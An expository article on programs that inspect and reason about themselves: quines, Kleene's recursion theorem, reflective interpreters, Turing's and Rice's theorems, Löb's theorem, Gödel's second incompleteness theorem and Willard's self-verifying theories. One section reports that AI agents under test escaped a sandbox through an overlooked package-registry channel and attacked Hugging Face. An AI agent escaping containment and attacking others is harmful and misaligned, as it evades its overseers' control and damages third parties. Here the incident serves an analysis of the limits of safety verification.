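# Programs that inspect and reason about themselves: self-reference, self-verification and machine introspection

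## What it means for a program to inspect itself

A program inspects itself when it examines its own code, its state while it runs, or what it is going to do. The subject goes back to the 1930s, when logicians worked out that a machine can take the description of a machine as input, including a description of itself. Today it ranges from a debugger's trace to a language model's remarks about its own reasoning. A system that could check itself reliably would save people a great deal of checking. But it is hard to decide how far people should rely on a system's check of itself, especially when the system can also change the part that does the checking.

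People often run four abilities together here, and ordinary software has examples of each.

- A program can have its own code. Programmers write C compilers in C (a compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor) and then feed the compiler its own source.
- A program can prove things about its code. A type checker looks for operations that cannot work, such as adding a number to a date. In a strictly typed language, a checker that passes its own source has produced a small proof: no run will ever hit that kind of mistake.
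- A program can report on its internal state while it runs. A web server counts the requests it has handled and the memory it is using.
- A program can change itself. A spam filter shifts the importance it gives to a word each time the user marks a message as junk.

Everyday programs already did most of this by 1987. Pattie Maes's *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, published that year, lists performance statistics, debugging information, tracing, self-optimisation and the self-modification of learning systems, but not proof.

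A system can have one of these four abilities without having another, so evidence of one is not evidence of another. The web server's counter works without a copy of the server's source. The spam filter changes itself without proof that the change helps, and the compiler can translate its own source without establishing that the translation is correct.

### Getting hold of one's own source

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. A print instruction followed by the source code in quotation marks is not enough, because the whole program is longer than the quoted text, and adding the missing part to the text makes the program longer again.

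The way out is to store a template with a gap in it, and to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. In the language Python one line is enough:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The template is the text between the quotation marks, `s = %r; print(s %% s)`. The `%r` marks a gap for a quoted text. The final instruction, `print(s % s)`, fills that gap with the template itself, quotation marks included. It also turns the template's `%%` into `%`, because Python requires a doubled percent sign in a template to produce a single one. The result is the whole line above, character for character.

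In this trick, the program both follows the stored text as a pattern and copies it as plain data. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that John von Neumann separated the same two uses in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, the constructor follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine.

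Printing is the least useful thing to do with the text. Once a program has built it, it can pass it to any other instruction:

```
s = 's = %r; me = s %% s; print(len(me))'; me = s % s; print(len(me))
```

This line prints 69, its own length in characters. The variable `me` holds the complete source, and the programmer could replace the length count with anything else, as long as they make the same change in the template.

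The general statement is the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. In words: take any procedure that works on two things, a program and an input. There is a program that, on every input, does exactly what the procedure would do if it received that input together with the program's own code. In symbols, following Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, let T be a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that computes t from two inputs. Then there is a machine R, computing r from one input, such that

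r(x) = t(⟨R⟩, x) for every x,

where ⟨R⟩ is the code of R. A further program can work out ⟨R⟩ from ⟨T⟩, so the theorem comes with a recipe.

Kleene's original proof is very short. Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, observes that statement and proof together took up the last two lines of a section. The proof needs one tool, a function S that builds an input into a program: S(p, y) is the program that, on input x, does what p does on inputs y and x. Now let E be the program that, on inputs m and x, first computes S(m, m) and then runs T on S(m, m) and x. Set R = S(E, E). Writing p(y, x) for the result of running p on y and x, and making no distinction between a program and its code:

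R(x) = E(E, x) = T(S(E, E), x) = T(R, x).

The first step follows from the definition of S, the second from the definition of E, and the last holds because R is S(E, E). The program E is the template, and S(E, E) is the template filled with itself.

For a working programmer, the theorem amounts to an extra instruction, which Hadzilacos calls GetSelf, that gives a program its own source code. Suppose a programmer wants to compute factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) with a program that runs its own code on a smaller number. She writes a procedure that takes a number x and a program M. If x is 0, it outputs 1; otherwise it runs M on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x. For x above 0, the procedure outputs 3x if M always outputs 3, and x² if M adds 1 to its input. The theorem guarantees that some program carries out this procedure with its own code as M, and that program computes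 the factorial. The same method works for any program that needs to use its own source code.

A closely related theorem applies to programs that change programs. Zhang and colleagues state it under Kleene's name, while textbooks credit it to Hartley Rogers. If f is a computable procedure that turns every program into some program, then there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function. Any mechanical method of rewriting programs therefore leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

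A program can therefore get a complete description of itself easily and without intelligence. Once it has its source, it can measure it, copy it, or simulate its own first thousand steps. But having the source does not guarantee that the program can answer general questions about what the source will do. For instance, no program can determine for all programs whether they ever stop, even when it has their source.

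### Reading and changing a run in progress

Source code is also the same on every run, so it does not contain the current value of a variable or the step the program has reached. The interpreter, the program that carries out another program's instructions, holds this kind of information, and in most languages the running program cannot access it.

In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) designed 3-Lisp, a language in which a program can inspect and change its own execution. 3-Lisp is a dialect of Lisp, a family of languages that treats programs as ordinary data. A 3-Lisp program can call a reflective procedure, which receives descriptions of the interpreter's environment and continuation at the moment of the call. The environment is the table that links variable names to their values, and the continuation is what remains to be done after the current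 step. The procedure can examine and alter both, then let the run resume from the altered versions. If it alters the continuation, it changes what the program does next.

A reflective procedure is a program, so an interpreter must run it too, and another reflective procedure can inspect that interpreter. Smith therefore defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one beneath it. He showed that a finite machine can produce the same behaviour, and he implemented 3-Lisp.

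Smith insisted that a self-model is not enough for reflection. Any general-purpose computer can run a model of itself, but the machine underneath runs the same way whatever the model contains. The quine, for example, could edit the copy of its source in `me` without changing a single step of its run. Smith also gives the example of a program for repairing electronic circuits. Its users would like to write down the rule "unless you have been told that the power supply is broken, assume that it works", and have the program reason that way from then on. An ordinary theorem prover could accept a description of a reasoner that follows this rule and reason about that reasoner, but it would not start following the rule itself. Smith required a causal connection in both directions, so that the state of the run determines the description and changes to the description take effect in the run. He held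 that a programmer cannot add this connection on top of a language that lacks it, so the designer has to build it into the core.

Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, summed up Smith's topic as programs that have information about their own text and the context in which they run. Maes generalised the idea beyond Lisp and defined a reflective system as one "which is about itself in a causally connected way". She explained causal connection with a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the numbers that represent its position change, and if the program changes the numbers, the arm moves. A reflective program has this kind of connection to its own computation. In her example of the benefit, a programmer traces a rule-based system by adding one rule about rules, which says that whenever a rule has the highest priority, the system should print it along with the data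 that triggered it. Without reflection, the programmer would have to modify the interpreter or rewrite every rule to print this information.

Maes wrote that a reflective system always has an accurate representation of itself. Nearly all the reflective languages she surveyed achieve this with a meta-circular interpreter, which is written in the language it interprets. The self-description stays accurate because it is the same code that runs the program. Maes saw a drawback in this, since a description that is good to reason with is often slow to run, and one that runs fast is often hard to reason with. She also described an alternative, declarative reflection, in which the self-description is a set of statements, such as a limit on running time, that the interpreter has to find a way to make true. In 1987 she considered it an open question to what extent anyone could build such a system.

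Even meta-circular accuracy has limits. The tower of interpreters has to end somewhere, and in practice it ends at a second interpreter written in another language. Maes remarked that this interpreter should be guaranteed to behave like the first, a guarantee that has to come from outside the reflective program. According to Smith, a program always reflects in terms of some theory of itself. 3-Lisp's theory includes environments and continuations, but a different theory of the same language could omit environments. The program's view of itself is also slightly out of date, because inspection runs new machinery that the view does not include. Inspection also doesn't recover past states. If a reflective procedure deletes a pending step from the continuation, the next inspection will correctly show that the step is not pending, but nothing in the continuation will indicate that it ever was.

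### Theories, proofs and what makes them trustworthy

Logicians use "reflection" differently, to mean a principle, stated inside a theory, that whatever the theory proves is true. The reader needs a few definitions to understand this principle and programs that prove things about their own code.

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with addition and multiplication. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, where x′ is the number after x. Another group of axioms, induction, lets us conclude that a statement is true of every number if it is true of 0 and is true of x′ whenever it is true of x. In this notation, 1 + 1 = 2 is 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. To prove it, the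 second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting 0′ for 0′ + 0 then gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

A program can check each step of a proof by matching symbols. Moschovakis calls a theory axiomatizable only if a program can always decide whether a supposed proof proves a given sentence. A program can also search for a proof by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but if the sentence has none, the search may never end.

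Peano arithmetic has no symbols for programs, but Kurt Gödel's numbering method makes it possible to express statements about them. The method assigns a number to every piece of text, so a statement such as "program p outputs 5 on input 3" becomes a statement about numbers. Together with the recursion theorem, this gives the second of the four abilities, because a program can compute its own number and then search for proofs about it.

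How far such a proof can be trusted depends on whether the theory behind it is consistent and whether it is sound. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is always consistent, because a contradiction cannot be true, but a consistent theory can still prove false claims about programs. For example, a program could check the proofs of Peano arithmetic one by one and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, this program never stops. Adding to Peano arithmetic the axiom that the program stops gives a theory that proves a false claim. By Gödel's second theorem this theory is still consistent, so looking for a contradiction would not reveal the error.

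In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every sentence provable, so an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Kleene recalled that when his teacher Alonzo Church learned of Gödel's results, he thought Church's formal system might be different enough to escape them. The system did escape them, and it contained a proof of its own consistency, but only because it was inconsistent, as Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later showed.

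### Weights and activations

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a difficult case because almost none of what determines their behaviour is source code. Most of it is in the weights, billions of numbers that are set by training and ordinarily stay fixed afterwards. The model turns incoming text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and combines them using its weights. The intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew for every input. The weights shape every word of output, but no step of the computation presents them to the model as something to read. Similarly, a routine that converts miles to kilometres multiplies by 1.609 each time it runs, but it can't display that constant unless a programmer adds a way to do so. Someone could find the constant by entering 1, and a model might likewise learn something about itself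 from its own outputs, but an outsider could do that just as well.

The recursion theorem guarantees that a program with access to its own description exists, and shows how to construct one, but training does not follow that construction. Zhang and colleagues argue that a bare model capable of completely modifying itself would have to recover an adequate description of its parameters (the weights) and of the mechanisms that execute them, though not necessarily a literal copy of every number. They find no evidence that current models can do this, and call what those models do show "quasi-introspection". They present this as a judgement about architecture, which the recursion theorem alone does not establish. An engineer could also give a model a tool that opens the file of its own weights. The model would then have its own description in the same sense as a quine does, as a very long string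 of data, which it would still have to interpret.

Activations are different because each layer takes the results of earlier layers as input, so the computation that produces the model's next word could use information about its internal state. Researchers have begun to test whether a model's statements about itself draw on that information. They plant a known pattern in the activations and ask the model what it detects.

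## Theorems on what a program can decide about its own behaviour

People who rely on a program usually want to know whether it will ever freeze, give a wrong result or do something forbidden. The simplest such question is whether a program ever stops, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved, in a slightly different form, that no program can answer it for all programs.

### A program that does the opposite

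Suppose that H is a program that takes the code of any program, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". With the recursion theorem, a programmer can then write a program P that does the following:

1. P obtains its own source code.
2. P runs H on that code.
3. If H outputs "halts", P goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", P stops.

If H outputs "halts" for P, then P loops and H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", then P halts and H is also wrong. So no program H is right about every program.

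Turing told Christopher Strachey a proof in a railway carriage in 1953. Strachey forgot the details and worried for years that the argument must be long, but in a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965) he wrote P as a routine of two instructions. In *Automata, Computability, and Complexity*, Lynch (2010) uses the same three steps to show that no program can decide whether a program accepts a given input.

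The proof also shows how to build, from any proposed H, a particular program P on which H fails, either because H gives the wrong output or because H never finishes. If H never finishes, P never gets past step 2, so it runs forever too.

P can't get around this by running itself to see what happens. Lynch gives the example of a program that obtains its own code, runs it on its own input, and adds 1 to the result. If the result were n, it would also have to be n + 1. This isn't a contradiction, because each run starts another and none of them finishes, so there is never a result. A program can run its own code on a smaller input, as the factorial program did, but if it has to wait for an identical run to finish, neither run will finish.

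### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that halting is one of many undecidable properties. In modern terms, if a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Examples include sorting every list correctly and computing the same thing as last week's version. The theorem does not apply to the length of the source code, or to whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which anyone can check by running it.

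The usual proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting, and *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) has a compact version. Take sorting as the property, and let Sort be a program that sorts correctly. Given any program A and any input i, write a new program T that does two things with a list x:

1. T runs A on i and throws the result away.
2. T runs Sort on x and outputs the sorted list.

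If A halts on i, T sorts every list. If A runs forever on i, T never reaches Sort, so it sorts nothing. We could therefore use a decider for sorting to determine, from the text of T alone, whether A halts on i. The same argument works for any property that an endlessly running program lacks, if we replace Sort with a program that has the property. If an endlessly running program has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property, since a decider for either one also decides the other by swapping its answers.

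Lynch also proves the theorem by self-reference. A program obtains its own code and runs the supposed decider on it. If the output is "yes", the program behaves like one without the property, and if the output is "no", it behaves like one with the property.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies this construction to a gate meant to approve a new version of an agent only if it is strictly better than the current one. No gate can do this perfectly, because being strictly better is a property of behaviour, and the construction produces a candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The easier task of returning just one improvement whenever a generator of proposals offers one is also impossible in general. Any search procedure fails for some generators, even if it can read their code, because a generator can make its proposal depend on what the procedure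 will decide. These are worst cases, though. An ordinary proposal does not contain a copy of the gate, and the gate may well judge it correctly.

Some questions about a program's text are also undecidable. According to Lynch, no program can list exactly those programs that have no shorter equivalent. If one could, a program R could obtain its own code, run the lister until it produced a program longer than R, and then do whatever that program does. R would then be a shorter equivalent of a program on the list, which is a contradiction.

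### Code that changes itself

It may seem that a program that rewrites itself escapes these theorems, since there is no fixed code for them to apply to. In most computers, instructions sit in memory in the same form as other data. As *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) explains, an ordinary instruction for copying data can therefore overwrite other instructions. Here is a small example:

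1. Add 1 to x.
2. Replace line 1 with "stop".
3. Go to line 1.

An interpreter for this program keeps the three lines in a table, together with x and the number of the current line. It repeatedly reads the current line from the table, carries it out and moves to the next. When it carries out line 2, it changes an entry in the table, just as it changed x earlier. The interpreter's code never changes. The interpreter and the original table together form an ordinary program that computes whatever the self-modifying program computes, so Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to it. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) cites an earlier method for rewriting self-modifying programs as programs that do not modify themselves.

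The two versions compute the same results but may take different amounts of time. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, argue that on modern processors a copy that also reproduced the timing would incur so much overhead that it could be detected. They propose using this to protect software from tampering.

Whether a program will ever modify itself is also undecidable, as *GNU epsilon* (2012) notes. If any program A is followed by an instruction that rewrites a line, the rewriting happens only if A stops. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can certify, for all self-modifying systems, that a safe one will stay safe as it changes. The paper adds that this does not make such systems unsafe. It also concludes that verifiable safety and unrestricted self-modification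 are incompatible. That is true for a single algorithm that must judge every system, but some individual systems can be verified. For example, the three-line program above rewrites itself, and it is easy to prove that it stops after adding 1 to x once.

### Finding an error and showing that there is none

If a program stops, anyone who knows how many steps it takes can confirm this by running it for that long. Running a program for any number of steps can't confirm in the same way that it never stops, because a program that has run for a million steps may still stop at the next one.

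Logicians call a statement Σ₁ if it asserts that some example passes a check that always finishes, and Π₁ if it asserts that every case passes such a check. "This program has an error" is Σ₁, and one input that triggers the error proves it. "This program has no error" is Π₁, and when there are infinitely many possible inputs, only a proof can establish it. No kind of machine-checkable certificate can exist for every program that runs forever and for no other program. If one did, a program could decide halting by alternating between running the given program and searching for its certificate, since one of the two would always succeed.

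In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (November 2026), Kang and Kim use this asymmetry to compare two events of that year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, many with proofs that a program can check. Kang and Kim describe both systems as a loop in which a statistical model guesses candidates and a mechanical check accepts or rejects each one. An attack needed only one break-in that worked, and a theorem needed only one proof, but the sandbox was secure only if there was no way out at all. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined weaknesses that no test had covered.

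A break-out happens during a run and need not affect the program's output. Rice's theorem does not cover it directly, so Kang and Kim repeat the reduction from the halting problem. They put a simulation of any program A in front of a program that breaks out, assuming that the simulation neither breaks out nor prevents the later break-out. The combined program breaks out if and only if A stops, so no program can sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

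It is tempting to think that a very good guesser would help, for instance a model trained on every known attack. Kang and Kim's main proposition rules this out. Let R(a, w) be a check that always finishes, where a is a problem and w a possible answer. For example, a could be a program, and w an input and a number of steps after which the program has misbehaved. A guesser produces candidates for a one after another, and a budget b(a) sets how many of them to try. The loop outputs "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the check, and "no" if all b(a) candidates fail. Then:

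- Every "yes" is correct, and the candidate that passed is the evidence for it.
- If no program can decide which problems have an answer, the loop outputs "no" for infinitely many problems that do have one.

To prove the second point, suppose the loop were wrong about only finitely many problems. A programmer could put the correct answers to those problems in a table and write a program that checks the table first and otherwise runs the loop. That program would always be right, which is impossible. The proof assumes only that the guesser is a program that always produces the next candidate. A better guesser finds more errors within the same budget, but some of the loop's "no" answers will still be wrong, and the loop doesn't indicate which ones.

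The proposition follows quickly from Turing's theorem, and Kang and Kim say they build on known results. The proposition gives no error rate, and infinitely many programs can still be a tiny share of those that people write. Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only if someone has proved it, so assurance has no degrees. By that definition, a million failed attacks by a skilled guesser give no assurance about the next one, although most engineers would reasonably trust the system more afterwards.

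Even a proof of safety depends on assumptions that it does not prove. Kang and Kim list four: the proof checker must be sound, the theory must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must express what people mean by it, and the mathematical model must match the system in use. The last condition failed in July. The tests treated a registry of software packages as only a channel for downloads, but agents could also make it send requests. Even with a valid proof based on that model, the agents would still have got out.

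### What the theorems leave open

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about methods that have to work for every program. For a particular program there may be an easy proof, and Rice himself wrote: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The following loop finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b, neither of them negative:

```
while b > 0:
    a, b = b, a % b
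```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when a is divided by b. The remainder is never negative and always smaller than b, so each pass lowers b by at least 1. The loop stops when b reaches 0, so the number of passes is at most the starting value of b. From 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. This argument covers infinitely many inputs because it is about a single pass rather than whole runs.

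Other loops have no obvious counter. One famous loop halves n if n is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if n is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 3, it produces 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Because n sometimes rises, it is not a decreasing counter. Nobody has proved that the loop stops for every starting number.

Language designers can also guarantee that every program halts, for instance by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. The answer to the halting question is then always "yes", but such a language cannot contain its own interpreter. Suppose it had an interpreter u(p, x) that gives the result of running any program p of the language on x. Then d(x) = u(x, x) + 1 would also be a program of the language, and running d on its own code would give a result one greater than itself. Lynch's self-running program avoided this contradiction by never finishing,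 but d must finish because every program in the language does.

Many questions about such programs remain undecidable. Rice pointed out that properties of the set of outputs are no easier to decide when his theorem is restricted to the primitive recursive functions, a class of this kind. For example, a program can take an input s, run some program A for s steps, and output 0 if A has stopped and 1 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 for some s if and only if A halts.

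Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorems do not apply to them. A machine with 64 bits of state, enough for eight letters of text, has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) configurations. Suppose it takes no input and each configuration determines the next. If it is still running after 2⁶⁴ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle, but at a billion steps per second the check could take about 585 years.

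The machine could not do this check on itself by keeping a table of its configurations, because it has eight bytes of memory and the table would need about 2.3 billion gigabytes, even at one bit per configuration. Adding memory doesn't help, because a machine with n bits has 2ⁿ configurations, which is always more than n. A larger machine could check a small one, but Kang and Kim point out that nobody could ever finish the check for real machines, which have billions of bits.

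In practice, programmers mostly use checkers that accept only what they can prove and reject everything else. An acceptance is therefore reliable, but a rejection may only mean that the checker found no proof. For example, a strict type checker rejects a program that adds a number to a date, even if that line would never run. *GNU epsilon* describes a similar compromise in garbage collection, the automatic recycling of memory. No program can always tell which data another program will never use again, so the collector recycles only data that the program can no longer reach. It keeps some useless data but never discards anything the program needs.

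The construction of P also works for these checkers. Let C be a checker that always finishes and accepts only programs that halt, and let P run C on P's own code, then loop forever if C accepts and halt if C rejects. C cannot accept P, because then P would loop. So C rejects P, and P halts. Anyone who trusts C can see that P halts, yet C does not accept it. A programmer could add P to C as an exception, but the new checker would reject its own version of P. The argument also assumes that C is sound, which is hard for a system to prove about itself, because a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency.

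## Theorems on what a formal theory can prove about itself

A program can check whether a text is a proof in a theory T, so Gödel's numbering turns "the number p encodes a proof of A in T" into a statement of arithmetic. "A has a proof in T" also becomes a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □A. They write Con(T) for the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. Con(T) therefore expresses the consistency of T in arithmetic.

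Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem in 1931. In modern terms, let T be a theory whose axioms a program can recognise and which contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. If T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and to ZF, a theory of sets strong enough for most of mathematics.

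"Enough arithmetic" usually means that T meets three derivability conditions for all sentences A and B. The arrow stands for "if ..., then ...".

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite text, and T can check that text by calculation. D2 holds because a proof of A followed by a proof of A → B becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. D3 is D1 proved within T, so T proves that if A has a proof, then "A has a proof" has one too.

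A very weak theory may fail to meet these conditions. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives the example of Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction and may fail D3 in particular. An artificial definition of "provable" can also violate the conditions. For example, Grobner calls a sentence provable* if T proves it and it is not the sentence 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the provable* sentences are exactly the provable ones, and T easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. But T cannot prove D2 for this definition, because T cannot rule out that A and A → 0 = 1 both have proofs, while 0 = 1 is never provable*.

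### Löb's theorem

The reflection principle for T consists of all sentences of the form □P → P, which say that if T proves P, then P is true. Anyone who relies on T's proofs accepts these sentences at least implicitly. In 1955 Martin Löb published the theorem that T can prove □P → P only if it can prove P.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself.

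The proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, that is, to "if L has a proof, then P". Logicians construct L in the same way as a quine, by filling the gap in a template with the template's own number. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by D2.
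4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, from line 7, because L is equivalent to □L → P.
9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

Without the assumption, the argument would stop at line 6.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the sentence 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so within T the sentence □P → P is equivalent to "P has no proof", which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. A theory that meets the three conditions and proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent. With this P, L is equivalent to "L has no proof", the sentence that Gödel used. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) adds that T itself can prove that if T is consistent, then Con(T) has no proof in T.

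Löb's theorem is also an obstacle for an agent that tries to prove that it can rely on the proofs of its successor.

### How much a theory's own verdict would be worth

Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent theory such as Church's also proves its own consistency. Consistent theories can also prove false statements about themselves. An example is the theory U, which consists of Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will succeed. U proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and therefore that U is inconsistent, because U contains Peano arithmetic.

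The theorem's more important consequence is that theories weaker than T cannot prove Con(T) either. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to justify reasoning about infinite sets by using only elementary reasoning about finite texts to prove it consistent. Such a proof would have been good evidence, because it would not have used the methods in doubt. But if a theory contained in T proved Con(T), then T would prove it too, which the theorem rules out. So a consistency proof for T needs at least one principle that T cannot prove.

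### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using one such principle. It concerns ordinals, which extend the whole numbers beyond the finite and can serve as counters. The loop for the greatest common divisor stops because a whole number gets smaller on each pass. A pair of whole numbers can also serve as a counter if pairs are compared by their first numbers, and by their second numbers when the first are equal. From (1, 0) the counter can drop to (0, 1,000,000) and then take another million steps. Every descent ends, although the starting pair does not limit the number of steps.

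These pairs correspond to the ordinals below ω², where ω is the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. Gentzen needed all ordinals up to ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic and gave a mechanical procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction.

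The argument uses only elementary arithmetic, apart from the principle that every descent below ε₀ ends. Gentzen also showed that Peano arithmetic proves the corresponding form of induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀ (recounted in Gadsby, 2025, *Properties of Selector Proofs*). Peano arithmetic cannot prove this induction for all of those ordinals at once, because then it would prove its own consistency.

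Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic may doubt this principle too. Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* describes a 2010 lecture in which Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, discussed two of the standard consistency proofs and found neither convincing. He seriously suspected that someone might one day find a contradiction. About a year later, the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced that he had found one, but he withdrew the claim after Terence Tao pointed out an error. Most mathematicians think Peano arithmetic is consistent mainly because they think its axioms are true of the whole numbers, rather than because of Gentzen's proof.

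### Adding consistency as an axiom

If T cannot prove Con(T), a logician can add it as an axiom. The result is a tower of theories:

T₀ = T, T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

Each theory in the tower proves the consistency of the one below it but not its own. John Harrison used an additional axiom in this way to prove the consistency of the logic of the proof assistant HOL Light. The theory containing all the tower's axioms cannot prove its own consistency either, so the construction can start again from there. Grobner describes how logicians continue the construction along the ordinals, often with reflection principles instead of consistency statements, and use the resulting hierarchies to measure the strength of theories.

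If T is sound, every theory in the tower is sound. If T is only consistent, a higher theory can be inconsistent. The theory U above, for example, is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so adding the true axiom Con(U) produces a contradiction. Moving to a higher theory doesn't help someone who doubts T, because every higher theory contains all the axioms of T.

If T is Peano arithmetic, a single axiom, "the theory that consists of T and this axiom is consistent", cannot replace the tower. The method that produces L can also produce this self-referential sentence, but adding it to T gives a theory that proves its own consistency in one line. By Gödel's theorem, that theory is inconsistent.

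### Willard's self-verifying theories

The computer scientist Dan Willard found theories weak enough to contain an axiom of this kind without contradiction, and published on them from 1993. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) explains that they treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers and not as a total function. Such a theory can express that x times y is z and prove that y times x is then also z, but it does not prove that every two numbers have a product. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) lists several papers on theories in which addition is still a total function and only multiplication is not.

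Products matter because proofs about proofs have to join texts, and joining texts that are coded as numbers requires multiplication. To put 456 after 123, we calculate 123 × 1000 + 456. Condition D2 states that a proof of A and a proof of A → B together give a proof of B, which is a longer text containing both. A theory that does not prove that products exist cannot prove in general that this longer text has a number. D3 causes the same difficulty, since a proof that A has a proof is usually much longer than the proof of A. Without these two conditions, the derivation of Löb's theorem stops at line 2.

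Doubling a number n times adds n binary digits to it, while squaring it n times makes it about 2ⁿ times as long. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore show that there are numbers long enough to encode enormous proofs.

Willard also had to change what counts as a proof. His theories use semantic tableaux, a method that breaks the negation of a sentence into parts and looks for a contradiction in every branch. This method has no rule for inferring B from A and A → B. Robert Solovay extended work of Pavel Pudlák to show that, with that rule, a theory cannot prove its own consistency even if it gives up addition as well and proves only that every number has a next one.

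Willard showed that, within these limits, the theories can include all Π₁ theorems of Peano arithmetic, restated with multiplication as a relation. One example is the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he obtained a form of the reflection principle for theorems similar to these. He also wrote there that Gödel's theorem "imposes sharp limits on how strong self-justifying systems may become". *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) used a different construction to obtain a self-justifying theory of sets.

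Willard's theories prove their own consistency by taking it as an axiom, which an inconsistent theory could also do. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's proof, in ordinary mathematics, that it does not lead to a contradiction.

### What Peano arithmetic proves about its parts

Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, since induction contributes one for every formula. Each proof uses only finitely many of them, and Andrzej Mostowski showed that Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of every finite set of its axioms.

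The consistency proof shows that the axioms are true, that the rules of inference preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. Alfred Tarski proved that Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. But for each number n, it can define truth for formulas of complexity up to n, where complexity is the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". By another theorem of Gentzen's, if finitely many axioms led to a contradiction, the contradiction would have a proof with no formulas more complex than the axioms. A single truth definition is therefore enough to show that no such proof exists.

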